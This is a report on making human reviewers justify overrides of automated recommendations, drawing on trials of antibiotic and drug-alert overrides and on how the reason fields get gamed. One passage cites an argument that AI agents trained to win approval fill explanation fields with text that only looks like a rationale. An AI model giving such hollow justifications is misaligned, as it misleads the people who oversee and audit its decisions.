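A more demanding option is for reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation. TechDispatch suggests this for work that isn't urgent, to detect automation bias. The office could then ask for a reason only when the reviewer's first answer and the recommendation differ, whichever one the reviewer finally chooses. Keeping the first answer and switching to the recommendation would take equal effort, so the threshold would be 0.5. If the two differed 1,500 times a year and reviewers switched in 500 of those cases, the office would get 1,000 reasons for overriding and 500 for switching.

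This method requires reviewers to read all 10,000 applications in full, and supporters of the simpler rule can fairly say that it gives up much of the time the office bought the model to save. Hurried reviewers could also avoid having to give a reason by entering whatever first answer they expect from the model. The office might therefore use the method on a few hundred cases a year, to check whether its reviewers' acceptances reflect their own judgement.

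## Does having to give a reason improve the decision?

Requiring a reason prevents some overrides, and supporters and critics disagree on whether most of those would have been bad. The best experiments on this question used statistical forecasts and fixed-rule alerts, not models that learned from past cases.

### Forecasters who had to record a reason

Goodwin (2000) studied people who adjust statistical forecasts. The series being forecast usually followed a regular pattern, but foreseeable special events, such as a sales promotion, sometimes disrupted it. Earlier research had found that people change reliable forecasts unnecessarily and ignore forecasts that would be an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

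Goodwin tried three remedies. In the first, the statistical forecast was the default, and people had to ask explicitly to change it. In the second, they had to record a reason for changing it. In the third, they gave an adjustment, such as "add 200", instead of a new forecast. People made better use of the statistical forecasts and became more accurate with either of the first two methods, but the third was less successful.

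This is direct evidence for requiring written reasons, because Goodwin measured forecast accuracy and not just how often people changed the forecasts. But the default also improved accuracy, though it required only an extra step and no explanation. So some or all of the benefit of recording a reason may have come from the extra step rather than from any thinking that giving a reason prompted.

*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article for business forecasters, mentions gut feeling as one motive for adjusting forecasts. Having to give a reason may help most with these adjustments, but it can still do harm if it also prevents a few valuable corrections. Suppose a forecaster changes 100 sales forecasts in a year. Eighty of the changes are hunches, each of which adds 20 units to the error, and 20 allow for promotions, each of which removes 200 units. If having to give a reason stops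 40 of the hunches and one of the promotion adjustments, the total error falls by a net 600 units. If it stops four promotion adjustments instead of one, the benefit disappears.

Promotions are also easy to notice and explain. A reviewer at the grants office may have to search the file for the letter that justifies an override, and an overloaded reviewer might give up before finding it. Goodwin's result is therefore most relevant to work in which people already know about any special facts and are tempted to make changes even when there are none.

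### Clinicians who had to justify an antibiotic

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds, bronchitis and similar infections, even though viruses cause the vast majority of them and antibiotics don't work against viruses. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) tested three ways to discourage this over 18 months, with 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. The researchers randomly assigned each practice to receive none, one, two or all three. Every clinician, including those in the control group, first received education on the prescribing guidelines.

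*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes one method that required a justification. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for a patient with a diagnosis such as influenza, an alert summarised the guideline against it. To go ahead, the clinician had to tick a box and type a reason in free text. The alert warned that the reason would appear in the patient's record, where other clinicians could read it. If the clinician left it blank, "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given" would appear instead. If the clinician cancelled the antibiotic, no reason was needed and nothing appeared in the record.

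This is an override requirement in which fixed rules supply the recommendation and a blank reason does not stop the decision.

The second method displayed a list of other treatments when the clinician entered the diagnosis. The third was a regular email that compared each clinician's prescribing rate with the lowest in the region. Clinicians outside the best tenth received the message "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The table gives the percentage of visits at which clinicians prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately, during the trial and in the year after it.

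| Group | Start of trial | Month 18 | Start of following year | End of following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 8.8% |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The rate fell by 18 percentage points in the justification group and by 11 points in the control group, so most of the drop would probably have happened without the requirement. Meeker and colleagues estimated that the requirement reduced the rate by a further 7.0 points (95% interval 2.9 to 9.1). An organisation that introduced the requirement everywhere at once and compared the rates before and after would have credited it with the full 18 points, more than twice its estimated effect.

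Seven points is a large reduction when few inappropriate prescriptions remain. If the justification group had only followed the control group's trend, it would have ended at about 12%. It ended at about 5%, so the requirement seems to have prevented more than half of the overrides that would otherwise have occurred.

### Why the clinicians prescribed less

The alert reminded clinicians of the guideline, required extra typing, and told them that colleagues might read their answers. Persell and colleagues expected all of these to matter. They describe the requirement as a change of default, since clinicians could still withhold an antibiotic without explaining why. They say defaults influence people because following one takes less effort, people may take it for a recommendation, and they tend to regret a bad outcome more when it results from an active choice. None of these effects requires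 the clinician to think harder about the patient.

Wang and Groene's (2020) review of 17 studies on changing doctors' behaviour, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, classifies required justifications as a change in the effort that an option takes. The antibiotic trial can't confirm this judgement about how the method works, because no group had only the typed justification or only the reminder.

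The group that received suggested alternatives comes closest to such a comparison. Its clinicians saw the suggestions on screen during the visit but did not have to explain their decisions. Their extra reduction of 5.0 points was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 7.8 points to an increase of 0.1, and it overlaps heavily with the interval for justifications. Requiring a written reason may have achieved more than on-screen advice would have, but the difference could be due to chance.

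The emails produced an extra reduction of 5.2 points without adding work to each prescription. Some clinicians received both the emails and the justification alert, and Meeker and colleagues found no significant evidence that either changed the other's effect. The emails are the closest the trial came to following up on repeated overrides, but they were based on counts of prescriptions, not blank justifications, and went to everyone in the group, not just people with unusual records. An office that can tell which overrides were wrong could consider this kind of feedback instead of requiring a written reason.

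### A pilot with no effect

In an earlier pilot at one large Chicago practice, the same research group randomly assigned 28 clinicians to combinations of the same three methods for a year (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*). Inappropriate prescribing fell by about four-fifths in both groups, from 22.2% to 4.7% of visits among the 14 clinicians who had to write justifications and from 29.4% to 5.9% among the 14 who did not.

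After adjusting for the other methods and for each clinician's earlier habits, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.98 for the requirement (95% interval 0.42 to 2.29), where 1 means no effect. The pilot is therefore consistent with the requirement more than halving the odds of an inappropriate prescription or more than doubling them. It was too small to detect an effect the size of the one in the larger trial, so it does not contradict that trial. Clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions in 889 visits during the year, which left little room for any method to reduce the number.

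The pilot is more informative about how people behave when they know they are being watched. All 28 clinicians had completed a lesson on the guidelines, agreed to take part and received up to $300 a month. Among ten other physicians at the practice who did not take part, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. Persell and colleagues think taking part may itself have changed the participants' behaviour. The physicians who did not volunteer may also have cared less about reducing antibiotic use.

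Clinicians could have avoided the alert by entering a different diagnosis, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it. Evasion would have reduced the share of respiratory visits with a diagnosis for which antibiotics are inappropriate, but that share rose from 26.0% to 28.7%.

Evidence from a different kind of prescribing is also inconclusive. Wang and Groene summarise a trial by Patel and colleagues with 96 primary care doctors, some of whom received an online list of their patients who were eligible for a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. These doctors had to choose whether to prescribe it for each patient and justify their choice. Over two months, the share of eligible patients prescribed a statin rose by 4.1 percentage points more than under usual care, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 13.1. When doctors also saw how their prescribing compared with their colleagues',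 the difference from usual care was 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 13.5. Because the trial combined the justification requirement with the list and the forced choice, even a clear result would not have shown the effect of the requirement alone.

The review *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing* reports that methods involving accountability and performance feedback reduced inappropriate antibiotic prescribing for children more consistently than digital tools alone. This fits the success of the emails at least as well as that of the justifications. An alert without follow-up may be the less effective part of the control.

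### After the alert was switched off

The larger trial's interventions ended after 18 months, and the researchers tracked the same practices for another year. Inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification group, while it continued to fall in the control group, from 14.2% to 11.8%. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports this as a rise of 6.5 percentage points relative to the control group, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 8.8. The gap between the groups shrank from about eight points to less than two.

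At the end of the year, only the clinicians who had received the emails still prescribed significantly less than the control group, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. The researchers suggested that clinicians may have quickly noticed when the on-screen prompts disappeared, while the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves. The follow-up covered 7,489 visits, and all the clinicians were volunteers from selected clinics.

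If writing justifications had taught clinicians to judge these cases better, much of the improvement should have lasted. Its disappearance suggests that it came mostly from the effort, the reminder or the prospect of colleagues reading the record. Thinking through the reasons may still have helped, since a prompt can make someone reconsider each time it appears without creating a habit. Either way, an office can't expect the effect to continue if it uses the requirement only as temporary training.

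### The overrides that the trial did not test

The trial's main outcome was the antibiotic prescribing rate at visits for diagnoses where guidelines advise against antibiotics, excluding patients with certain other illnesses or infections. By this definition, every override counted was a mistake, and any reduction was an improvement. The trial shows that requiring a justification can prevent bad overrides, but not whether clinicians would still make good ones, because the main outcome included no good overrides.

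The alert's designers had also excluded many of the cases in which an override would have been reasonable. The alert did not appear if the patient's record listed a condition that made the guideline less applicable, such as heart failure or chronic lung disease, so clinicians could prescribe for those patients without giving a reason. Other offices can do the same where they know the exceptions in advance. If the grants office knows that its model misjudges self-employed applicants, it can stop asking for reasons in those cases while it fixes the model. It can't exempt errors that nobody has discovered yet, which are the ones it most needs reviewers to catch.

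The Chicago pilot included a small check on harm. A physician reviewed the records of patients who had not received an antibiotic at the first visit and came back within 30 days with a bacterial infection of the airways. In eight of the 18 return visits, an antibiotic at the first visit might have helped. None of those eight patients died or had a long hospital stay. The cases were spread evenly across the groups, so there was no sign that the justification requirement had caused them, but eight cases could have revealed only a very large difference.

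### What kind of accountability makes people think

The antibiotic researchers drew on psychological experiments about accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to someone. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed those experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought only under particular conditions. People have to know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and they should not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about both accuracy and how the decision was reached. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and those who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they did.

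The usual override box fits these conditions poorly. It opens after reviewers have made the decision, which encourages them to defend it. Reviewers may also assume that the office agrees with its own system's recommendation, and the easiest way to satisfy the office is then to accept that recommendation. Still, reviewers who know from experience that the box will open might decide more carefully because they expect to have to explain themselves. This effect should be strongest if they believe that whoever reads their reasons wants accurate decisions rather than just fewer overrides.

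In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants carried out a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong, so they could make errors of omission and commission. Those held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias.

The participants had to answer for their performance whether or not they followed the aid, so the experiment supports making reviewers accountable for acceptances as well as overrides. Supporters of override reasons sometimes cite results like this as evidence for their rule, which covers only overrides. The grants office would come closer to the experiment by telling reviewers each morning that a colleague will ask about a few of their decisions, including both acceptances and overrides.

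The wording of the request for a reason may matter too. Psychologists gave 73 people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and asked them to choose one and estimate how likely they were to be right. When the same people wrote down reasons for and against each answer on a further set of questions, the errors in their estimates fell by 11%. In a second experiment, writing one reason against the chosen answer reduced errors by 4%, while writing one in favour made little difference.

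In an ordinary override box, reviewers give a reason for their own choice, which is the kind of reason that helped least. A better prompt might be "What is the strongest evidence for the recommendation, and why do you still disagree?" The reviewer of the woman's grant application could answer that her tax return shows an income over the limit but predates the loss of her job. These experiments used trivia questions to measure whether people knew how confident to be, so they are a reason to test such a prompt but don't prove that it improves decisions.

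### Experiments with AI advice

More recent experiments give people advice from an AI system and measure whether they can tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 of them, most published between 2023 and 2025. Many tested additions meant to help, such as explanations of the advice. These additions improved people's ability to rely on the right advice in seven studies, reduced it in five and had no explicit effect in six. A feature that seems likely to make people think can make them worse at judging advice, and requiring a reason could do the same.

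The review excluded studies that measured only how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. By that standard, a fall in the override rate is not evidence of better decisions. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants decided in stages, so the researchers could see how the advice changed each person's answer and distinguish people who dropped a correct judgement from those who dropped a mistake.

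Twenty of the studies also used novices. People with no training in a task may have few sound reasons to override a recommendation, and a requirement that helps them could hinder an experienced caseworker. The antibiotic trial used experienced professionals but did not count sound overrides. Neither that trial nor Goodwin's experiment sent a person's repeated unexplained overrides to someone else for review, so neither tested the full control.

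### An experiment that would settle the question

An office could test whether requiring reasons improves decisions by randomly assigning reviewers to three groups. The first would give no reasons, the second a reason for each override, and the third a reason for every decision. Each reviewer would handle the same mix of cases, for which the experimenters know the right answers.

Suppose each group has 100 reviewers, who each decide 50 grant applications. The AI's recommendation is right for 40 of them and wrong for 10. In the group that doesn't have to give reasons, the average reviewer overrides six of the wrong recommendations and four of the right ones, so the group makes 600 useful overrides and 400 harmful ones. The next table compares these totals with two invented results for the group that has to explain its overrides.

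| | No reasons | Override reasons, mainly hunches disappear | Override reasons, all overrides fall equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful overrides | 600 | 540 | 420 |
| Harmful overrides | 400 | 160 | 280 |
| Override rate | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| Correct decisions | 84.0% | 87.6% | 82.8% |

In both invented results, the override rate falls from 20% to 14%. In the first, reviewers drop mostly hunches, and the group makes 180 more correct decisions out of 5,000. In the second, they drop sound and unsound overrides at the same rate, and the group makes 60 fewer correct decisions. A manager who looked only at the override rate would count both results as equally successful.

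The experiment also needs fewer reviewers if it counts useful and harmful overrides separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in accuracy from 84.0% to 82.8%, the office would need about 600 reviewers in each group. This assumes that decisions by the same reviewer are slightly correlated, with an intraclass correlation of 0.02. But the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch would fall from 60% to 42%, which the office would be almost certain to detect with 100 reviewers in each group.

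The group that explains every decision would show whether the problem is writing reasons or having to write them only for overrides. If the override-reason group caught fewer wrong recommendations than the no-reason group, and the group that explained everything did not, the critics would be right that the unequal burden causes the harm. If both groups made fewer harmful overrides and kept the useful ones, requiring reasons only for overrides would be the better choice because it needs much less typing. If both groups made fewer useful overrides, the extra work may be leaving reviewers less time to read the files.

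Testing escalation would require a fourth group, whose members give override reasons and know that a quality officer will look into repeated blanks. Comparing this group with the second would show what the threat of review adds. This part of the experiment would need longer than an afternoon in a laboratory, because at an override rate of 20%, a reviewer needs about 250 applications to reach the 50 overrides on which the grants office bases its test.

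The experimenters could mix old applications whose outcomes have been verified into reviewers' ordinary work, without identifying them or paying grants on them. If colleagues sit together, the experimenters should assign each team to a single group, because people may copy one another's habits. Persell and colleagues considered this risk in the Chicago pilot. Reviewers should keep their normal caseload, since critics expect most of the harm among people who are short of time.

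## Are the recorded reasons true, and how is the control gamed?

A reviewer who stops to think before writing a reason may decide better even if the written reason is false. But an auditor looking for favouritism, or a developer looking for faults in the system, needs the reason to be true. Most of the evidence on whether recorded reasons are true comes from hospital software that warns doctors about the drugs they order. The software applies fixed rules, not a learned model, and doctors are often right to ignore its warnings, so the results may not carry over to a more accurate system.

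### Four million overrides in two Saudi hospitals

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined the drug alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh from June 2015 to December 2017. The software produced 4,446,730 alerts about duplicate drugs, unusual doses, allergies and similar problems, and physicians overrode 4,231,743 of them (95.2%). To override an alert, a physician had to choose a reason from a menu and then saw a prompt for free text.

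| Recorded reason | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Physician Approved Override" | 1,835,154 | 43.4% |
| "No Overridden Reason Selected" | 1,594,313 | 37.7% |
| "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" | 329,606 | 7.8% |
| "Physician Clinical Judgement" | 231,177 | 5.5% |
| Seven other menu items | 228,032 | 5.4% |
| Free text | 13,461 | 0.3% |

The two most common entries make up 81% of the total, and neither gives a reason. "Physician Approved Override" repeats what is already in the log. "No Overridden Reason Selected" was a menu option, so software that checked only for blank fields would have reported the field as 100% complete.

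The free-text entries were no better. About two thirds were meaningless, such as "S", "CCCC" or "Gjgfh". Some of the readable ones, such as "allowed by doctor", didn't explain the override either.

Even the most specific of the common codes doesn't always fit the alert. Physicians chose "Physician Reviewed Drug Interaction" 329,606 times but overrode only 310,096 drug-interaction alerts, so at least 19,510 of those entries were for other kinds of alerts. The physicians may have checked for interactions, but that check doesn't explain why they ordered the same drug twice or exceeded the usual dose.

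Two pharmacists then read the patients' records for a random sample of 307 overrides and judged 244 (79.5%) appropriate. The sample contained similar numbers of most types of alert, although duplicate-drug alerts accounted for 79% of all overrides. Weighting the results by how common each type was raises the appropriate share to about 87%, but that figure depends heavily on the 37 duplicate-drug alerts in the sample. Physicians did worst on the two types of drug-allergy alert, where the pharmacists judged 39 of 74 overrides appropriate.

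These physicians explained almost nothing, yet most of the sampled overrides were appropriate, so a poor record doesn't prove a poor decision. Alsaidan and colleagues did not report whether overrides with a reason were more often appropriate than those without one, so their results can't show whether a missing reason is a warning sign.

A record like this also does little to help an auditor find the inappropriate overrides. In a study of intensive care units summarised by CRICO, an insurer for Harvard's hospitals, about four in five overrides were appropriate, but the inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with potential or definite harm from a drug.

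### Comparing the reason with the patient's file

Clinicians at 36 American primary care practices had a more informative menu. When they ordered two drugs likely to cause serious injury together, they could override the alert only by choosing one of five reasons. For *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) took the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and randomly picked eight overrides each had made from 2009 to 2011. The researchers judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, then checked the clinicians' reasons against the patients' records.

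| Reason | What counted as confirmation | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" | The clinician ordered the test in time, such as within two weeks for the heart drug digoxin | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" | The clinician changed the dose as advised or, if the alert advised no dose, monitored the patient and made any necessary change | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" | Enough time had passed on both drugs (five half-lives of the newer one) | 63 of 78 (81%) |

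The monitoring and dosing reasons are promises. A clinician may have sincerely meant to order a blood test and then forgotten, misleading anyone who later relied on the reason. "Already tolerated" is a claim about the past, so it could have been false when the clinician chose it. Slight and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have picked a reason at random to get past the alert.

In 80 cases, clinicians chose "other" and left the explanation blank. The records contained a possible reason for 70 of these. These reasons may not be the ones the clinicians had in mind, but they are further evidence that an unexplained override can be reasonable.

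The results may understate how reliable clinicians were, because some patients could have had their tests elsewhere. The sample also included only frequent overriders, who may be less careful than their colleagues about keeping such promises.

Clinicians often give a promise as their reason for overriding an alert. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) collected about two million override reasons from ten American healthcare organisations for *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*. In 40% of them, the clinician promised to monitor the patient or take precautions, or simply noted the interaction. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 661 of 742 overrides (89%), the clinician chose a reason that promised a later action, such as repeating the measurement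 or reviewing the chart. An auditor can check such a reason only after the clinician has had time to act.

Some false reasons come from badly designed menus. In Wright and colleagues' study, seven of the ten organisations offered reasons that had nothing to do with drug interactions, often because they used one menu for every type of alert. Clinicians chose these irrelevant reasons, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", 84,911 times.

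A reason can also be reliable for one type of alert and unreliable for another. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (Rehr, Wong and colleagues, 2018) studied one hospital's intensive care units, where clinicians could dismiss an alert as an "inaccurate warning". They gave this reason for only 268 of 26,501 overrides. Two reviewers compared 93 of the 268 with the patients' files and found 61 (66%) appropriate.

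For drug-allergy alerts, the figure was 40 of 48. In 30 of those 40, the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction. For drug-interaction alerts, it was 0 of 15, because the warnings were accurate and the patients were at risk. The clinicians may have thought close monitoring in intensive care made the warnings irrelevant. A developer who counted the codes without reading the files might have switched off 15 valid warnings.

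### Seven ways to game the control

The clinicians who promised a test but didn't order one gained only a quicker way past the alert. Gaming means satisfying the measured requirement without serving its purpose. A reviewer can do this by entering an uninformative or misleading reason, or by keeping the override out of their own record.

| What the reviewer does | Field completeness | Override rate | Evidence |
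|---|---|---|---|
| Types filler | Rises | Unchanged | Observed with drug alerts |
| Picks a generic code | Rises | Unchanged | Observed with drug alerts, but often innocent |
| Pastes in an old reason | Rises | Unchanged | Observed elsewhere in medical records; conjecture for override reasons |
| Has a language model write the reason | Rises | Unchanged | Conjecture |
| Accepts to avoid the form | Rises if the field would have been blank | Falls | Conjecture |
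| Changes an input so that the recommendation changes | Rises if the field would have been blank | Falls | Wrong inputs observed, motive unknown |
| Passes the case to a colleague | Depends on the colleague | Falls for the reviewer, perhaps not for the office | Shifting of responsibility observed; passing cases on to avoid the form is conjecture |

Filler is the easiest form of gaming to spot. Wright and colleagues cite earlier studies in which users who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters. If the grants office's reviewers had typed "ok" in the 100 fields they left blank, field completeness would have risen from 90% to 100% and an escalation rule that counted only blanks would have flagged no one, but substantive completeness would have stayed at 55%.

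Generic codes have the same effect, but they are harder to call gaming. The Riyadh menu included "Physician Approved Override", which was true of every override. A reviewer who picks a vague code may be avoiding the question or may have found nothing better on the list.

Copied text can also raise substantive completeness, because an old reason may look specific. *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* (Boonstra, Jonker and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews and observations of staff in one department of a Dutch hospital. Several people described copying text from one part of the record to another to save time. The study wasn't about override reasons, so it shows only that busy professionals copy text when the software allows it. Repeated wording doesn't prove that a reason is false, since forty applicants may each have lost a job and sent a letter from their employer.

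A language model with access to the application could write a more convincing entry, such as "job ended 3 March, employer's letter on page 4", before the reviewer had opened the file. If reviewers used such entries for all 450 overrides that lack a specific reason, substantive completeness would rise from 55% to 100%. An auditor who compared the entries with the files might find nothing wrong, but the entries would still be useless as evidence of why the reviewers decided as they did.

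Lumbroso (2026) makes a similar argument in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* about AI agents that have to explain their own choices. He writes that an agent that has learned to win approval will fill the field with text that merely looks like a rationale. This argument is theoretical and is not evidence that human reviewers do the same. Some reviewers would probably use a language model only to tidy up a reason they had already given.

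Reviewers might accept recommendations they disagree with to avoid filling in the form. This is also conjecture, but it is plausible because some Allegheny screeners were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. If the grants office's reviewers had accepted the recommendation in the 100 cases where they left the reason blank, the override rate would have fallen from 10% to 9%, field completeness would have risen to 100%, and substantive completeness would have risen to 61%. The reports would have looked better even though reviewers had made 100 decisions they disagreed with.

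We can't tell from the antibiotic trial how common this is, because its results don't show how many clinicians changed their minds and how many just wanted to avoid typing.

### Wrong inputs and cases passed to someone else

More evidence exists on false inputs, because researchers can compare what clinicians enter with other records. *Examining clinical decision support integrity* (Gupta and Raja, 2014) studied an emergency department where doctors ordering a CT scan for a suspected clot in the lung had to enter a blood test result, and some results triggered an alert. The researchers compared 1,296 entries with the laboratory's figures and found 1,175 accurate (90.7%). In 55 cases (4.2%), a wrong entry prevented an alert and may have led to an unnecessary scan.

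Those 55 cases are fewer than half of the 121 wrong entries. If doctors had entered false results mainly to avoid the alert, a larger share of the wrong entries would probably have avoided it. In AuntMinnie's *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, Gupta said the study could not assess the doctors' motives. The headline therefore claims more than the study can support. However, a physician in the Dutch hospital told Boonstra and colleagues about making up data to get past a pop-up.

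Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, looked specifically for gaming. Their software asked clinicians about a patient's injury and advised against an X-ray if the answers indicated a low risk of fracture. A researcher compared the answers with the clinicians' notes for 158 randomly chosen patients. The notes contradicted 1.3% of the entries and confirmed 10.7%, but were too incomplete to check the remaining 88%.

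According to the records, clinicians who used the software followed the guideline on ankle X-rays in 92.6% of visits, compared with 61.8% for those without it. But they also X-rayed ankles more often, in 64.3% of visits compared with 48.9%. Tajmir and colleagues point out that these clinicians' patients had more serious injuries, which may explain the higher X-ray rate. False answers that made X-rays look justified could also produce high recorded compliance alongside more X-rays, and the check against the notes was too incomplete to rule them out.

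Passing a case to a colleague who knows more about it can be proper, but doing so to put the override on the colleague's record is gaming. Wright and colleagues found 52,886 reasons that placed responsibility elsewhere, such as "defer to pharmacist". The software did not necessarily tell the pharmacist, so possibly nobody took responsibility. In free-text comments on the blood-pressure alert, clinicians also commonly deferred to another physician. These clinicians overrode the alerts themselves, so their comments show that they were willing to shift responsibility, but not that people hand over cases to avoid the form.

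Clinicians could also postpone the blood-pressure alert by choosing "remind me next visit". They did so 182 times, and in 18 of those cases chose it more than once. An office that lets reviewers postpone a recommendation should count postponements separately. Otherwise, a reviewer can postpone to avoid both accepting the recommendation and explaining an override.

Boonstra and colleagues also found that staff shared login details. If reviewers at the grants office did the same, some overrides would appear under the wrong name, and the escalation rule could flag someone who had never seen the cases.

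### Asking for reasons that someone can check

Alsaidan and colleagues recommend removing the "no reason selected" option from the Riyadh menu. Wright and colleagues' figures suggest that every override would then have a recorded reason, since the two organisations that required a reason always got one, while those that made it optional got one for between 8% and 82% of overrides. But the change would not make the reasons informative, because physicians who now choose "no reason selected" would probably choose "Physician Approved Override" instead. The office would then lose an accurate count of unexplained overrides.

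A better menu would require facts. When a grants reviewer picks "information out of date", the software could ask which figure is wrong and which document shows it. The reviewer would enter "income" and select the employer's letter, which takes a few seconds if the letter is already open. A reviewer who hasn't looked at the file would have to find a document to cite, and inventing one is riskier than typing "ok". The menu options should also depend on the type of recommendation. Rehr and colleagues cite research in which menus tailored to the alert raised the rate of appropriate reasons by about 12%.

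The menu needs an option for reasons that no document can support. A reviewer may have learned something by phone, or noticed that two accounts of the same events conflict. If the form accepts only document references, the reviewer will either cite an irrelevant document or accept the recommendation. A reason such as "information from a phone call" can still be checked if the reviewer records the caller's name and the time.

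When a reviewer's reason promises a later action, the software should create a task for it. Wright and colleagues recommend that drug alerts let the doctor order the monitoring test directly from the alert window, but only one of their ten organisations had done this, and only for a few interactions. At the grants office, choosing "will verify income later" could add the check to the reviewer's list with a due date. The reviewer might still not do the check, but the software would record whether they did, so nobody would have to search old files to find out.

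Lumbroso proposes that a recorded decision should also include the condition under which it would have been different. The reviewer of the woman's application might write, "I would have refused if her employer had said she was still working." An auditor can check this by ringing the employer. A reviewer can invent the condition as well as the reason, but an invented condition may be caught this way, whereas an auditor has no way to check "professional judgement". The proposal is untested for human reviewers and would add to their typing, so the office should try it only on large or disputed grants.

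These checks only help if someone does them. Lumbroso warns that fields nobody checks turn into ceremony, "a stamp with more boxes". The office also has to treat an invented reason as more serious than a missing one, because reviewers will learn to make something up if a blank leads to an awkward conversation and a false reason has no consequences.

### Auditing the grants office's reasons

The grants office reports that 90% of its 1,000 overrides have a completed reason field, and that 550 (55%) have a specific reason. To find out how many of those reasons hold up, an auditor takes a random sample of 100 of the 550 and compares each one with the application file. The file supports 80 of them. The estimated share of all overrides with a supported reason is therefore:

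**Share with a supported reason = (550 ÷ 1,000) × (80 ÷ 100) = 44%**

If 80 of the 100 sampled reasons are supported, the 95% interval for all 550 is about 71% to 87%, so roughly 39% to 48% of all overrides have a supported reason. The central estimate, 44%, is about half the 90% that the office reports, and this gap can arise without any reviewer lying. Of the 46 percentage points between the two figures, 35 come from vague codes and meaningless text, and 11 from specific reasons that the file doesn't support.

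The auditor should separate the 20 unsupported reasons that the file contradicts from those it neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose the file contradicts five and contains nothing on the other 15. If all 15 are true, then 95 of the 100 reasons are true, and 52% of all overrides have a true recorded reason. The plausible range is therefore 44% to 52%, before allowing for sampling error. Without this distinction, a badly kept file would look like dishonesty. A low rate of contradictions could also seem reassuring when most entries were impossible to check, as with the ankle injuries.

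At ten minutes a file, the audit takes about 17 hours. Its results can be used to assess the office but not individual reviewers, because each of the 20 contributes only about five reasons to the sample. A reviewer who invents 30% of their reasons would have a 17% chance of passing all five checks. If the auditor finds one contradicted reason, they should read all of that reviewer's specific reasons, about 27 in a typical year, before drawing any conclusion.

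The auditor should not know which reviewers override often, because knowing this could affect how the auditor reads a borderline file. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* took a similar precaution. The people who judged its 300 overrides knew that the doctors might include frequent overriders, but not how often each doctor overrode alerts.

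The auditor should also use records that the reviewer didn't write. Gupta and Raja could detect wrong entries because the laboratory kept its own results. At the grants office, an employer's letter or a tax record is better evidence than the reviewer's notes, which may repeat the same mistake or fabrication.

Even a reason supported by the file may not be the reviewer's real one. A reviewer who approves a neighbour's application as a favour can cite a genuine letter, and can use a language model to find a fact to cite in any file. The auditor can check whether the reviewer applies the reason selectively, or whether they opened the cited document before deciding. A short conversation with the reviewer about a recent case may reveal more than either check, because someone who read the file can usually explain what was in it.

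### Checking acceptances and using misleading test cases

An audit of override reasons misses people who accept a recommendation just so they don't have to give a reason, so the office also has to check a sample of its 9,000 acceptances. If the auditor reads a random 100 and finds six in which the file clearly contradicts the recommendation, that suggests about 540 bad acceptances a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 250 to 1,120. Even 250 would be a bigger problem than the 100 blank reason fields.

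The sample wouldn't show why reviewers accepted the recommendations. Some may have missed the contradiction, and others may have seen it but decided the form was too much trouble. The office can learn more by comparing acceptances before and after it introduced the form, or between quiet mornings and busy afternoons. If reviewers accept more bad recommendations when they are busy, the office should reduce the workload or shorten the form before it accuses anyone of gaming.

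When someone changes an input, the software should record the original value, the new value, who changed it, and the recommendation before and after. Many changes will be corrections, such as replacing last year's income with this year's. The auditor needs to check the new value against an outside record only when the change altered the recommendation so that the reviewer no longer had to override it. The office should count such a change, if correct, as a disagreement with the original recommendation, so that reviewers neither gain nor lose by fixing the data.

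The ICO lists "mystery shopping exercises" as one way organisations might test whether human review is meaningful. It describes these as providing deliberately misleading information if the human disagrees with the AI, but does not explain how to run them. One interpretation is that when a reviewer rejects a recommendation in a test case, the software presents a plausible but false argument for accepting it. A reviewer who has read the file should be able to say why the argument is wrong.

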